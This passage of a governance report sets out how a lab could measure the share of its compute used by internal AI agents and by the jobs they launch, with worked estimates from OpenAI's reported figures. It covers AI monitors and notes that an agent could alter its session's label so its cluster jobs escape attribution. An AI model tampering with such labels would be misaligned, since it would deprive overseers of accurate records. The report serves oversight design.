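Labs also use AI models as monitors, which read what agents have written and done and flag anything that looks dangerous or dishonest. There is a reasonable case for counting monitors with the agents, since a lab needs more monitoring when its agents do more. But a lab that counted them could appear to automate more of its research just by watching its agents more carefully. At the lab with 7,000 chips running agents, counting another 1,400 chips used for monitoring would raise the share from 10 to 12 percent without any more research getting done.

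Labs should report monitoring on its own line, outside both shares. Dean and Larsen already give it a separate entry in their database, with a pointer to the monitored work. A lab could also use that pointer to report how much monitoring it does per chip-hour of agent work. A monitor that uses tools to investigate belongs on the same line, because it is checking the research rather than carrying it out.

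Agents started by other agents count as internal agents if they do part of the same work. Otherwise a lab could lower its reported share by having one agent hand every task to others. The lab should count each agent's own compute once. For example, if an agent uses 10 chip-hours and starts four others that use 5 each, the total is 30. If the lab's software records all 30 under the first agent and then lists the other four again, it will report 50.

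Some repetition does use compute, however. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If one agent posts a result and the other eight read it, the lab's chips process the same text eight more times, and all of that processing belongs in A.

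An agent sometimes starts a model as the subject of an experiment rather than as another agent. If a research agent launches a job to test a new model on a thousand coding problems, for example, the job counts in L, and its compute should not also count in A.

### Other staff, mathematics and quick questions

A lawyer at the lab who has an agent compare contracts is using an internal agent, and so is a recruiter who has one arrange interviews. Their agents belong in A when the total is all compute, but not when it is research compute, because lawyers and recruiters aren't researchers. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction in another of their metrics, the number of AI researchers at a company, which excludes legal, marketing and business staff. It also excludes people who build products on top of existing models, so their agents should be left out of the research share too.

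Compute counts as used by internal agents when the agent works for the lab, whichever of the lab's servers it runs on. A researcher at the lab may use its public product, and that compute should count as internal agent inference even though the work looks like a customer's. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors would have to check whether models on the customer side were doing research for the lab. Lifland also notes that a lab might use another company's models for its research. The chips running those models are not part of the lab's compute, so they belong in neither A nor T, but the lab should disclose this use separately. Otherwise it could lower its share by switching its researchers to a competitor's agents.

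Mathematics is harder to classify. Suppose the lab's staff run an unreleased model on a famous unsolved problem for a week. If they mainly want to know what the model can do, the run is an evaluation. If they want the proof, the model is working as an internal agent. Its compute should then count toward the share of all compute, but not the share of research compute, because the work is usually not AI research. If the problem came from the lab's own AI research, such as how fast a training method can learn, the compute would count toward both.

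Staff will often want both the proof and the measurement. A practical test is whether they would keep the model running until the proof was finished, even after they knew how capable it was. If so, it is agent work. The classification matters because such projects can be large. If a mathematics project took over 7,000 of the invented lab's research chips and the lab counted it as AI research, the agents' share would double from 10 to 20 percent for that week.

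A short chatbot answer to a researcher's question does not count, because the model uses no tools and does not carry out a multi-step task. Excluding such answers has little effect on the result. A question and answer might come to 1,000 tokens. An agent that takes 200 steps and reads 20,000 tokens at each one handles 4 million, though the lab can avoid recomputing much of the repeated text. Westover and Sheffield sensibly treat activities that use little compute as negligible. A lab that can't separate chats from agents in its records could include the chats and say so.

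### Categories that add up

A lab can avoid double counting by putting every chip-hour in exactly one category, based on what the chips were doing and for whom. It should record who launched the job in a separate label. An experiment that an agent submitted then counts under experiments, and its label lets the lab include it in L. If agent-launched runs were a category of their own, the same chip-hours would fit in both categories.

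Even careful proposals can leave it unclear what each category includes. In Dean and Larsen's example of a public report, customers use 19 percent of compute, classifiers that check for misuse 4 percent, capabilities research 64 percent, other research 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. The remaining 2 percent is customer traffic that the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen define this traffic as part of customer serving, but the figures add up to 100 only if the 19 percent excludes it, so customers may have used either 19 or 21 percent. The example also has no category for internal inference, so the agents' compute is presumably within the 68 percent for research, and a reader could not calculate their share.

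The categories below do not overlap. The numbers describe a new hypothetical lab with 100,000 identical chips, each doing the same job all week. The last column shows how many chips in each category were working on runs launched by agents.

| Category | What it includes | Chips | In agent-launched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External serving | Customers' requests and the checks on them for misuse | 28,000 | 0 |
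| Research agents | Agents doing AI research and engineering for staff, including agents they start | 6,000 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | Generating and scoring attempts in the main training runs | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Other training | Pretraining, mid-training and all other post-training | 22,000 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic data | Making training material in bulk | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation | Testing models and grading the results | 3,000 | 1,000 |
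| Experiments | Small test runs, the checks within them and minor research uses such as chatbot answers | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Monitoring | AI systems that check the research agents | 1,000 | 0 |
| Other internal agents | Agents for lawyers, recruiters and other work outside AI research | 2,000 | 0 |
| Idle | Chips that are available but not in use | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 9,000 |

Research compute is 60,000 chips, which is everything except external serving, the other internal agents and idle chips. The research agents use 6,000 of these chips, so the agent inference share is 10 percent. Adding the 9,000 chips in agent-launched runs gives an agent-directed share of 25 percent. As a percentage of all 100,000 chips, the two shares are 8 and 17 percent, because they then include the agents that work for lawyers and recruiters. A reader who thinks reinforcement learning attempts should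 count as agent work can add the chips they use to the research agents' 6,000 and get 30 percent of research compute.

Most classification mistakes would not change either share. A small reinforcement learning test, for example, could reasonably count as an experiment or as training, and labs that chose differently would still report the same agents' share. The boundaries of the research agents category and of research compute need careful checking, as do the labels that show which jobs an agent launched.

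## Measuring the compute that runs the agents

A lab can measure internal agent inference, the A in both shares, fairly easily because every step an agent takes is logged. The lab can add up the log entries and convert the total into chip-hours. Outsiders don't have the logs, but OpenAI has published enough about its researchers' use of agents to support a rough estimate.

### What the lab records

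At each step, an agent sends a request to a server that runs the model. The server's log typically lists the account that sent the request, the model used, and the number of new input tokens, input tokens reused from a cache, and output tokens. The account shows whether the request came from staff or a customer and, if each team has its own account, which team sent it.

Each request repeats the whole task so far, but the model has to process only the new text. When the model reads a token, it calculates intermediate results that it will need for every later token, and the server stores these results in a cache.

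Most of the tokens in an agent's log can come from the cache. *State of AI coding spend*, which covers $2.3 million of usage by 800 developers, found that 94.8 percent of tokens were cached text, 5 percent were new text and 0.2 percent were written by the model. The developers submitted their own data and many were heavy users, so the mix at a lab could differ.

An internal billing system multiplies each count by a price and charges the total to a team's budget. The bill is convenient because it puts models of very different sizes into one unit, but it tracks compute only as well as the prices do. For example, if a lab charges its own teams the API price and then cuts that price for customers, recorded agent use will fall even if the agents use just as much compute.

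### From tokens to chip-hours

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Only active parameters count because many large models use just some of their parameters for any one token. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which is minor in short texts but can add a lot in very long ones.

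The next step is to divide by the speed of the chip:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency is the fraction of its theoretical speed (for an H100, about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour) that the chip actually reaches.

We assume that the agent in the earlier example, which handles 4 million tokens in 200 steps, has the same mix of tokens as the 800 developers had. It runs on a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, and the efficiencies are also assumptions.

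| Tokens | Number | Operations | Efficiency | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 200,000 | 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 30% | 135 seconds |
| Reused from the cache | 3,792,000 | almost none | | almost none |
| Written | 8,000 | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3% | 54 seconds |

The task takes about three chip-minutes, or 0.05 chip-hours. The model wrote only 4 percent of the tokens it processed, but writing them took 29 percent of that time.

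Writing is slower because a chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch parameters from memory. When a model reads, it can process thousands of tokens at once, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the active parameters again for every token. Servers reduce the waste by answering many requests at once, but writing still uses the chip much less efficiently than reading. That is one reason API prices are usually several times higher for written tokens than for new text.

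Cached tokens take little compute, but they occupy memory, and the chip has to read them again whenever it generates a new token. If the cache were lost and the model had to process all 4 million tokens afresh, the task would take 46 chip-minutes instead of three. An agent can lose its cache while it waits hours for an experiment to finish, because servers delete stored results after a while.

A lab can time its own servers on typical requests to find out how many tokens of each kind a chip handles per second, so it doesn't need to rely on this arithmetic. The formula is more useful to an outside auditor checking the lab's answer, but the auditor would need to know the number of active parameters, which labs rarely publish for their best models.

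### Chips that serve staff and customers together

Many requests from staff run on the same servers as requests from customers, often at the same moment on the same chip, so the lab has to divide the chip-hours between them. Dividing them in proportion to tokens is simple but can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a group of servers handles the following requests in a day. As in the example above, writing a token takes ten times as much chip time as reading a new one. Reusing a cached token takes a fiftieth as much, which is another assumption.

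| | Customers | Staff's agents |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 300 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Reused from the cache | 500 billion tokens | 1,000 billion tokens |
| Written | 60 billion tokens | 5 billion tokens |
| Share of all tokens | 45% | 55% |
| Share of chip time | 88% | 12% |

The agents handle more than half of the tokens but use about an eighth of the chip time, because most of their tokens come from the cache.

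That leaves the time when chips have no requests to process. If the group has 10,000 chips, it has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and these requests would keep it busy for about 193,000 of them. The agents account for 22,500 of the busy hours. If the lab also gives them a proportional share of the idle time, their total rises to 28,000. As with other standby chips, the lab could instead assign all the idle time to customers.

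### OpenAI's figures in dollars

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. The 90th percentile was over $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly.

The figures have since risen fast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's October figures and their growth since September, so the September figures can be calculated.

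| Daily use per researcher at API prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

About a tenth of the researchers covered in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) used more than $23,000 a day. The paper describes them as using "up to" that amount, but it is the 90th percentile.

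Usage has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The growth has not been smooth. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median as reaching about $150 in June, staying near that level into July and then climbing steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may come from a higher price per token rather than more work. OpenAI says that its later increases can reflect more expensive models and changes in how the models and their software behave, as well as more activity.

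These figures are based on API prices rather than OpenAI's own costs. They leave out the average, the number of researchers, the number of tokens and the chip-hours. OpenAI says its measurements cover most but not all use of coding agents. It counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but excludes staff elsewhere in the company.

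### OpenAI's figures in hours and tokens

OpenAI also compared the time its agents run with the time its people work. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, or roughly one agent running continuously for each person. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

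Running time is a poor guide to compute, because an agent uses hardly any inference while it waits for a test to finish. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured running time at OpenAI in June by including gaps of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses and leaving out work that ran as part of an automated script. If OpenAI used the same method in August, an agent that spent 25 minutes of every half hour waiting would count as running the whole time.

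Staff also used agents unevenly in June. On June 11, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day across several agents. Nearly 29 percent of OpenAI's users ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff can use, so they have little reason to use less.

OpenAI published growth rates for token use by department, but not the amounts. The rates compare the median worker's output tokens in June 2026 with November 2025, counting both Codex and ChatGPT.

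| Department | Growth in median output tokens |
|---|---|
| Research | 56 times |
| Customer support | 32 times |
| Engineering | 27 times |
| Legal | 13 times |

Without the starting amounts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which department uses the most. A 27-fold increase among engineers, who adopted agents early, could easily mean far more tokens than a 32-fold increase in customer support. The medians also exclude anyone who had not used either product in the previous 28 days, and they don't reflect the heaviest users.

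Counting only output tokens leaves out most of what agents process. OpenAI found that Codex produced 99.8 percent of its staff's output tokens by June, so staff had almost entirely switched from chatbots to agents. An agent usually reads much more text for each token it writes than a chatbot does. The compute for the median researcher may therefore have grown by more than 56 times, unless newer models or better servers reduced the compute needed per token.

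OpenAI also sorted the tokens of its research organization's agents by activity, using a list of research tasks developed by Epoch AI. The list divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results and communicating them. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of output tokens.

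The breakdown shows what researchers ask agents to do, but it doesn't reliably show how much compute each activity uses. An agent that watches a training run may read long logs and write one line, so counting only output tokens would understate the compute it uses. Failed attempts also use compute. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimate that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

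### An estimate for OpenAI

With a few assumptions, the August figures give a rough estimate of the agents' share of OpenAI's compute.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per researcher per day | $600 | OpenAI |
| 90th percentile | $7,000 | OpenAI |
| Distribution of use | lognormal | assumption |
| Number of researchers | 2,000 | assumption |
| Cost of serving | 40% of the API price | assumption |
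| Days of use per year | 365 | assumption |
| Total compute budget | $50 billion | OpenAI's plan for 2026 |

The total depends on the average researcher's use, which OpenAI did not publish. A lognormal distribution is a common model for quantities such as income, where most values are modest and a few are enormous. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is:

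σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e<sup>σ²/2</sup>:

mean = 600 × e<sup>1.84</sup> ≈ $3,800 a day

For 2,000 researchers, that makes about $7.5 million a day at API prices, or $3 million at cost. The total at cost is $1.1 billion a year, which is 2.2 percent of a $50 billion budget. If half of the budget goes to research compute, as in 2025, the agents use 4.4 percent of research compute. The share of research compute is the better comparison because OpenAI's figures cover only the research organization.

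Most of the inputs are uncertain. The next table changes one at a time and shows what happens to the 2.2 percent.

| Input | Range | Agents' share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mean use per day | $940 to $7,500 | 0.5% to 4.4% |
| Serving cost as a share of API price | 10% to 60% | 0.6% to 3.3% |
| Number of researchers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1.1% to 4.4% |
| Days of use per year | 250 to 365 | 1.5% to 2.2% |
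| Total budget | $60 billion to $40 billion | 1.8% to 2.8% |

The mean has the widest range. Its lower limit, $940, requires no assumption about the distribution. It is the average if half the researchers used nothing, 40 percent used exactly $600 and the top tenth used exactly $7,000. There is no similar upper limit, and $7,500 is simply about twice the lognormal mean. If all five inputs are wrong in the same direction, the share could be anywhere from 0.04 to 16 percent.

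The mean is so uncertain because it depends on the heaviest users. In this lognormal distribution, the top tenth of researchers account for 74 percent of all use, and the only figure OpenAI published about their use is the level at which that group begins. If nobody used more than $20,000 a day, the mean would fall from $3,800 to about $2,400. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing the mean.

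### Checking the estimate against agent-hours

OpenAI's figure for running time offers a partial check. If the average researcher used $3,800 and 25 agent-hours a day, each agent-hour was worth about $150 at API prices. That is high compared with the rate for Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who ran 100 agents for a month at a price of $1.3 million. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts his usage at roughly $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if the agents never stopped.

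The implied number of chips also looks too high. At 40 percent of the API price, an agent-hour would cost OpenAI about $61. At the rental prices given earlier, $1.95 to $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, that cost implies that each running agent would occupy between 14 and 31 H100-equivalents. The invented agent above used three chip-minutes for 200 steps. Even if it had finished in ten minutes, it would have occupied only about a third of a chip.

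Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI measures running time, for instance if it leaves out agents that other agents start. The newest models may also be much larger than the invented one. But the simplest explanations are that the lognormal mean is too high or that serving costs OpenAI much less than 40 percent of the API price. Correcting either assumption would lower the estimate, so 2.2 percent is more likely to be too high for August than too low.

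By October the share was probably much larger. With the same assumptions, a median of $2,400 and a 90th percentile of $23,000 give a mean of about $11,400 a day and an annual cost of $3.3 billion, or 6.6 percent of the budget. But OpenAI's compute spending was presumably growing too. If it totaled $50 billion for 2026 and grew at the threefold annual rate Epoch AI has estimated, it would have reached about $65 billion a year by mid-October. The agents' share would then be about 5 percent, compared with 2 percent in August.

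The agents' use, valued at API prices, cannot keep doubling every month for long unless those prices stop tracking the cost of compute. At that rate, agents that used 5 percent of OpenAI's compute in October would need all of it by about March 2027.

The estimate may also leave out the AI systems that monitor the agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely by kind of work. If OpenAI's dollar figures exclude monitoring and all the agents are monitored, monitoring would use another 0.4 percent of the August budget.

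### Why token counts alone mislead

Counting tokens instead of dollars can mislead an outsider, because a token can take very different amounts of compute on different models. By the rule of two operations per active parameter, a token on a model with 400 billion active parameters takes four times as many operations as one on a model with 100 billion. If researchers move their agents from the smaller model to the larger one and the agents process the same number of tokens, the compute quadruples but the token count stays the same.

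Customers can quickly change which models they use, and researchers probably can too. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier.

The same tokens from the same model cost more when they are served faster. Steinberger's agents handled 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 79,000 tokens per request and $2.16 per million tokens. Without the "fast mode" he used, the bill would have been about $300,000, or 50 cents per million tokens. A server can answer faster by handling fewer requests at once, which uses more chip time per token. Some of the extra price therefore probably reflects extra compute, but the bill alone isn't enough to work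 out how much.

The cost of a given piece of work is also falling. The analysis *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* tracked the cost of running models that reach a given score on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The cost halved every 1.7 to 2.4 months, depending on the statistical method. If it halved every two months, work that cost $64 in January would cost $1 the following January. A lab's agents could then do far more research while using the same share of its compute or less.

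Better chips and software have a similar effect on tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 77 percent more agent work. A lab whose servers improved at the same rate could process about 77 percent more agent tokens without giving agents a larger share of its compute.

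## Measuring the experiments that agents start

The agent-directed share includes both the compute that runs the agents and L, the compute used by the runs that agents launch. To measure L, a lab needs to know how many chip-hours each job used and whether an agent launched it. Cluster schedulers record chip-hours well but usually record nothing about agents, because they were designed to track people and projects.

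### What the scheduler records

Many research clusters use Slurm, a free scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that prints Slurm's job records, lists more than 100 fields. The table shows the most useful ones for the invented experiment from the start of this report, in which an agent tested a change to a training program on 64 chips.

| Field | Meaning | Invented entry |
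|---|---|---|
| User | Who submitted the job | The researcher |
| Account | Which budget pays for it | Pretraining research |
| JobName | What the submitter called it | smaller-steps-test |
| AllocTRES | Hardware the job received | 64 chips |
| Submit | When it joined the queue | 10:00 |
| Start | When it began to run | 11:30 |
| End | When it stopped | 17:30 |
| Priority | A number that affects its place in the queue | 2,000 |
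| SubmitLine | The full command that submitted it | The command, with its options |

The hardware, start and end fields are enough to work out the job's 384 reserved chip-hours.

A lab can undercount the compute used by jobs that run more than once. Slurm can put a failed job back in the queue and run it again under the same job number, but by default its sacct command shows only the latest run. Suppose a job on 1,000 chips fails after 20 hours, restarts and finishes in another 30. It used 50,000 chip-hours, but the default report would show 30,000. To get the full total, the lab has to request the earlier runs as well.

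Kubernetes, another common system, starts packaged programs on a cluster's machines and can keep an audit log of every request if an administrator turns the log on. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, each entry includes the logged-in user, the time, the network address and the name of the program that sent the request. An agent's software could identify itself by that name, but the sender fills it in, so the documentation warns administrators not to trust it.

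In the invented experiment, the agent worked in the researcher's session and under her name, so every entry in the table would have been the same if she had typed the command herself.

Agents commonly seem to work under a person's account. On a mailing list for people who run computing clusters, one contributor to *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* says he lets his agent "submit slurm jobs as me". Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* notes that some users of its cluster run Claude Code or Codex to monitor and manage their jobs. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, which sets rules for Purdue University's computing centre, makes users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, as if they had typed it. That rule is sensible for discipline, but it means the records don't show whether the user or the agent did something. A frontier lab could set up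 its agents differently.

### Counting jobs and counting chip-hours

Counting the jobs that agents submit, without measuring their size, would be simpler but can give a badly wrong estimate of how much compute agents use. A job trace from 2023, before labs used agents much, illustrates the problem. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analysed six months of jobs on two clusters that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop language models. One cluster, Kalos, had 2,416 chips and ran about 20,000 jobs on them.

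| Type of job on Kalos | Share of jobs | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything else | 3.9% | 5.2% |

On one cluster, the average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as many chip-hours as the average evaluation. Usage was less skewed on the other cluster, Seren, but pretraining still accounted for 69.5 percent of the chip-hours with only 0.9 percent of the jobs.

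With a mix like this, the agents' share of jobs can rise while their share of chip-hours falls. Suppose agents had submitted all the evaluations on Kalos and half of the pretraining, by both job count and chip-hours. They would account for 94.5 percent of jobs and 48 percent of chip-hours. If the agents submitted twice as many evaluations the next month, but people submitted all the pretraining, the agents' share of jobs would rise to 96.3 percent and their share of chip-hours would fall to 1.6 percent.

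A frontier lab in 2026 runs far more reinforcement learning, but its jobs still vary enormously in size, so L has to be a total of chip-hours.

Chip-hours can overstate how much computing an experiment does, because they include time when the chips are reserved but idle. In one programming evaluation that Hu and colleagues examined, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 percent of the reserved time, and checking the finished programs took another 19 percent while the chips sat idle, so the model ran for only about half of the time. If agents submit many such evaluations, their share of reserved chip-hours will be larger than their share of the operations.

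The priority field also helps show whether an agent's jobs displace other research. The laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on whatever was left, so evaluations waited longest in the queue even though they were the smallest jobs. When an agent's jobs run this way, they take little compute from anyone else's work.

### Separate accounts for agents

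The most direct remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that the user field shows when an agent submitted a job. But if all the agents share one account, the lab can't tell whom they were working for. Arvados, a system that runs scientific workflows, has had this problem. Amstutz explains in *submit containers as different users on HPC* that Arvados submits everyone's jobs as a single user called "crunch". Clusters set quotas by user, so many people can end up sharing one person's quota.

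A lab could avoid this by giving each researcher a second account for their agents and charging it to the same budget as the researcher's own account. Another solution is to use the Kubernetes audit log, which has separate fields for the user who logged in and the user they acted for. If an agent logged in as itself and acted for a researcher, the log would record both names.

Separate accounts for agents work only if researchers use them. Each new account needs permission to read the right data and code, whereas an agent in a researcher's own session already has her permissions. A researcher in a hurry may start the agent in her own session, and its jobs will then look like hers. The lab would undercount L without knowing by how much.

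A separate account can also combine many experiments in one record. Duke University gives agents their own connection profiles for its cluster. When an agent connects, the software reuses any job already running for that profile, so one job can cover many of the agent's commands. A lab with a similar system would know how many chip-hours its agents had reserved, but not which experiments had used them or how long the chips had been idle between commands.

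### Labels that jobs inherit

Agents can stay in the researcher's account if each job has a label showing who launched it. Slurm already has a suitable label, the Workload Characterization Key (WCKey). SchedMD's *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management* explains that each job is charged to only one account, but a WCKey can group jobs from many accounts. A climate project might use one to add up its jobs charged to the physics and computer science departments. An AI lab could use two keys, "person" and "agent".

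Slurm can read the key from an environment variable, a setting that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. The software that runs an agent could therefore set the key to "agent" at the start of a session. Jobs that the agent submitted, directly or through a script, would then have the right label.

If nobody chooses a key, Slurm uses the researcher's default and marks it with an asterisk, so the lab can report those chip-hours as unlabelled instead of assuming that a person launched the jobs.

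Misspelled keys are a smaller problem. By default, a job with the key "agnet" creates a new key, and its chip-hours are left out of the agents' total. Users can enter any text unless the administrator enforces a fixed list, according to SchedMD's *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey* (2026). AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools for Amazon's cloud, has the same problem because it puts project names in Slurm's comment field, which Slurm doesn't check. It recommends submitting jobs through a script that writes the comment in a standard form.

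A fixed list prevents misspelled keys, but it can't detect an agent's job that has the key "person". An agent that controls its own session can change or delete the environment variable, perhaps just by copying an old script that sets a different key. It is safer to add the label where the agent can't change it. SchedMD's *Charge back for specific users* advises a customer to use a submit filter, a small program that adds the right key to each job as it arrives, rather than rely on users to add it. That customer's filter would choose the key based on the part of the cluster the job asked for, while a lab's could use the kind of session the request came from.

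Labels can still get lost when work passes through other software. Suppose an agent adds a test to a list that an evaluation system runs every night. The evaluation system submits the job hours later under its own account, without the "agent" label unless somebody designed the system to copy it. A lab that relies on labels has to check every such system.

### Matching agent logs to job numbers

A lab can also start from the agents' logs, which contain the commands the agents ran as well as the token counts. When the scheduler Slurm accepts a job, it returns a job number, which is recorded in the log. In slides on using agents with research clusters, Lentner shows an agent submitting a simulation, getting back the number 41229884, checking on the job until it finishes, then downloading and analysing the results. A lab could collect these job numbers, look them up in the scheduler's records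 and add up the chip-hours of the matching jobs.

This method works on past jobs as far back as the lab has kept both sets of records, and researchers don't have to do anything differently. The log also contains the researcher's request, which helps show who designed the experiment.

The search has to find replies to job submissions, not every mention of a job number. An agent that watches a colleague's training run may write that run's job number hundreds of times. If the lab counted every job number in the log, one agent checking a month-long run on 10,000 chips would add about 7 million chip-hours to L.

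Job numbers aren't unique either, because Slurm starts numbering again when it reaches a maximum, and two clusters can use the same number. So the lab has to match the cluster and the time as well. Slurm also gives each run of a job an identifier that changes when the job restarts and is unique across the whole system.

Log matching will miss some of the jobs that agents start. An agent may run a script that submits 200 jobs and prints only "done", or a researcher may use an agent whose logs the lab doesn't collect. Labels miss different jobs, so a lab that used both methods could compare them to see how much each one misses.

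### Classifiers that read job descriptions

Chan and colleagues suggest a classifier for sorting jobs by activity. A similar classifier could use each job's name, command, folder and timing to predict which jobs came from agents. It would need no new accounts or labels, and it could work on records from years ago.

A job's purpose is easier to identify than whether a person or an agent started it. Hu and colleagues sorted jobs into types using the division that ran them and details such as their names, but had to leave some unclassified. A job called "eval-math-7b" is probably an evaluation, but either a person or an agent could have chosen that name. An agent that starts from a researcher's last script may keep her naming style. Timing is only a weak clue, because people have long used simple scripts to submit large batches of jobs overnight.

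Even a good classifier can give a biased total. Suppose agents submitted 2,000 of 10,000 jobs, and the classifier is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds. It finds 1,800 of the agents' jobs but also labels 800 of the people's jobs as agents', so it reports 26 percent instead of 20. If the lab knows the error rates, it can correct the count:

true share = (reported share − 0.1) ÷ 0.8

The same correction doesn't work reliably for chip-hours, because one mistake about a very large job can outweigh thousands of correct answers about small ones. But there are few very large jobs. On Kalos, about 640 pretraining jobs used 94 percent of the chip-hours over six months. That is about 25 a week, few enough for somebody to ask each team how its jobs started. A lab could check its largest jobs by hand and use labels, log matching or a classifier for the rest.

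### Who launched a run?

Perfect records would still leave some cases to decide, because a person and an agent can both contribute to one job.

**A person designs the experiment and an agent submits it.** For example, a researcher tells an agent to train the same model at three learning rates she has chosen. The agent fills in the settings and sends the command, but she would probably have run the experiment anyway. Counting the job as agent-launched helps measure how much routine work people have handed over, but it isn't evidence that an agent directed the research.

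**An agent designs the experiment and a person approves it.** The agent reads last week's results, proposes a new test and waits for a researcher to agree. If she rejects or changes one in five proposals, she is still choosing which experiments the lab runs, but if she has approved the last 500 without a change, the agent is choosing them in practice. A lab could learn more by recording how often people reject or edit proposals than by recording only that they approved them.

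The result can also depend on who runs the final command. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* treats a coding assistant as an agent once it may run commands or submit jobs independently. If a researcher copies the tool's command and runs it herself, the policy still classes the tool as an assistant, even if it designed the whole experiment. This distinction makes sense for the policy's purpose, which is to protect a shared cluster. A lab that used the same test to measure automation could lower its reported share by asking staff to run the commands.

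**An agent restarts a failed job.** A person designs and submits a training run that should take a month. A chip fails on the tenth day, and an agent restarts the run from its last saved state. If the lab counts the restart as agent-launched, the chip failure moves the remaining two thirds of the run into L.

Such restarts matter because failures are common and can affect the largest jobs. About 40 percent of the jobs in the Shanghai trace failed. Hardware and network faults caused only 11 percent of the failures that Hu and colleagues analysed, but the jobs with those faults accounted for more than 82 percent of the chip time of all the failed jobs. The laboratory then built a system in which a language model helped find the cause of a failure and software restarted the training automatically. Engineers were spared from getting up at night to do this, but the people who had planned the training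 still decided what the model would learn.

A restart should therefore keep the label of the original job. This is easy when Slurm puts the job back in the queue, because the job number stays the same. An agent that submits a new job to replace the failed one has to record the old number. If the agent also changes the experiment, for example by trying a different training method because the original did not work, it has launched a new run.

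**An agent works alone.** A researcher asks an agent to make a small model better at arithmetic and gives it a budget of 5,000 chip-hours. The agent picks the experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. These jobs count as agent-launched under any reasonable rule, even though the researcher chose the goal and the budget.

### One week of jobs under four rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. In one week, a lab uses 10 million chip-hours for research, including 1 million to run its agents. The other 9 million go to the following jobs.

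| How the job started | Jobs | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person designed and submitted it | 1,500 | 4.0 million |
| A person designed it and an agent submitted it | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| An agent designed it, a person approved it and the agent submitted it | 1,000 | 0.8 million |
| An agent restarted a person's failed job | 40 | 2.5 million |
| An agent chose, ran and followed up on it alone | 4,000 | 0.2 million |
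| Total | 9,540 | 9.0 million |

Most of the restarted chip-hours belong to one large training run that failed early on Monday morning. The agent inference share is 10 percent whatever the lab decides about these jobs, but the agent-directed share varies fivefold depending on that decision.

| Which jobs count as agent-launched | L | Agent-directed share |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs an agent submitted, including restarts | 5.0 million | 60% |
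| All jobs an agent submitted, except restarts of people's jobs | 2.5 million | 35% |
| Jobs an agent designed | 1.0 million | 20% |
| Jobs an agent designed and ran without approval | 0.2 million | 12% |

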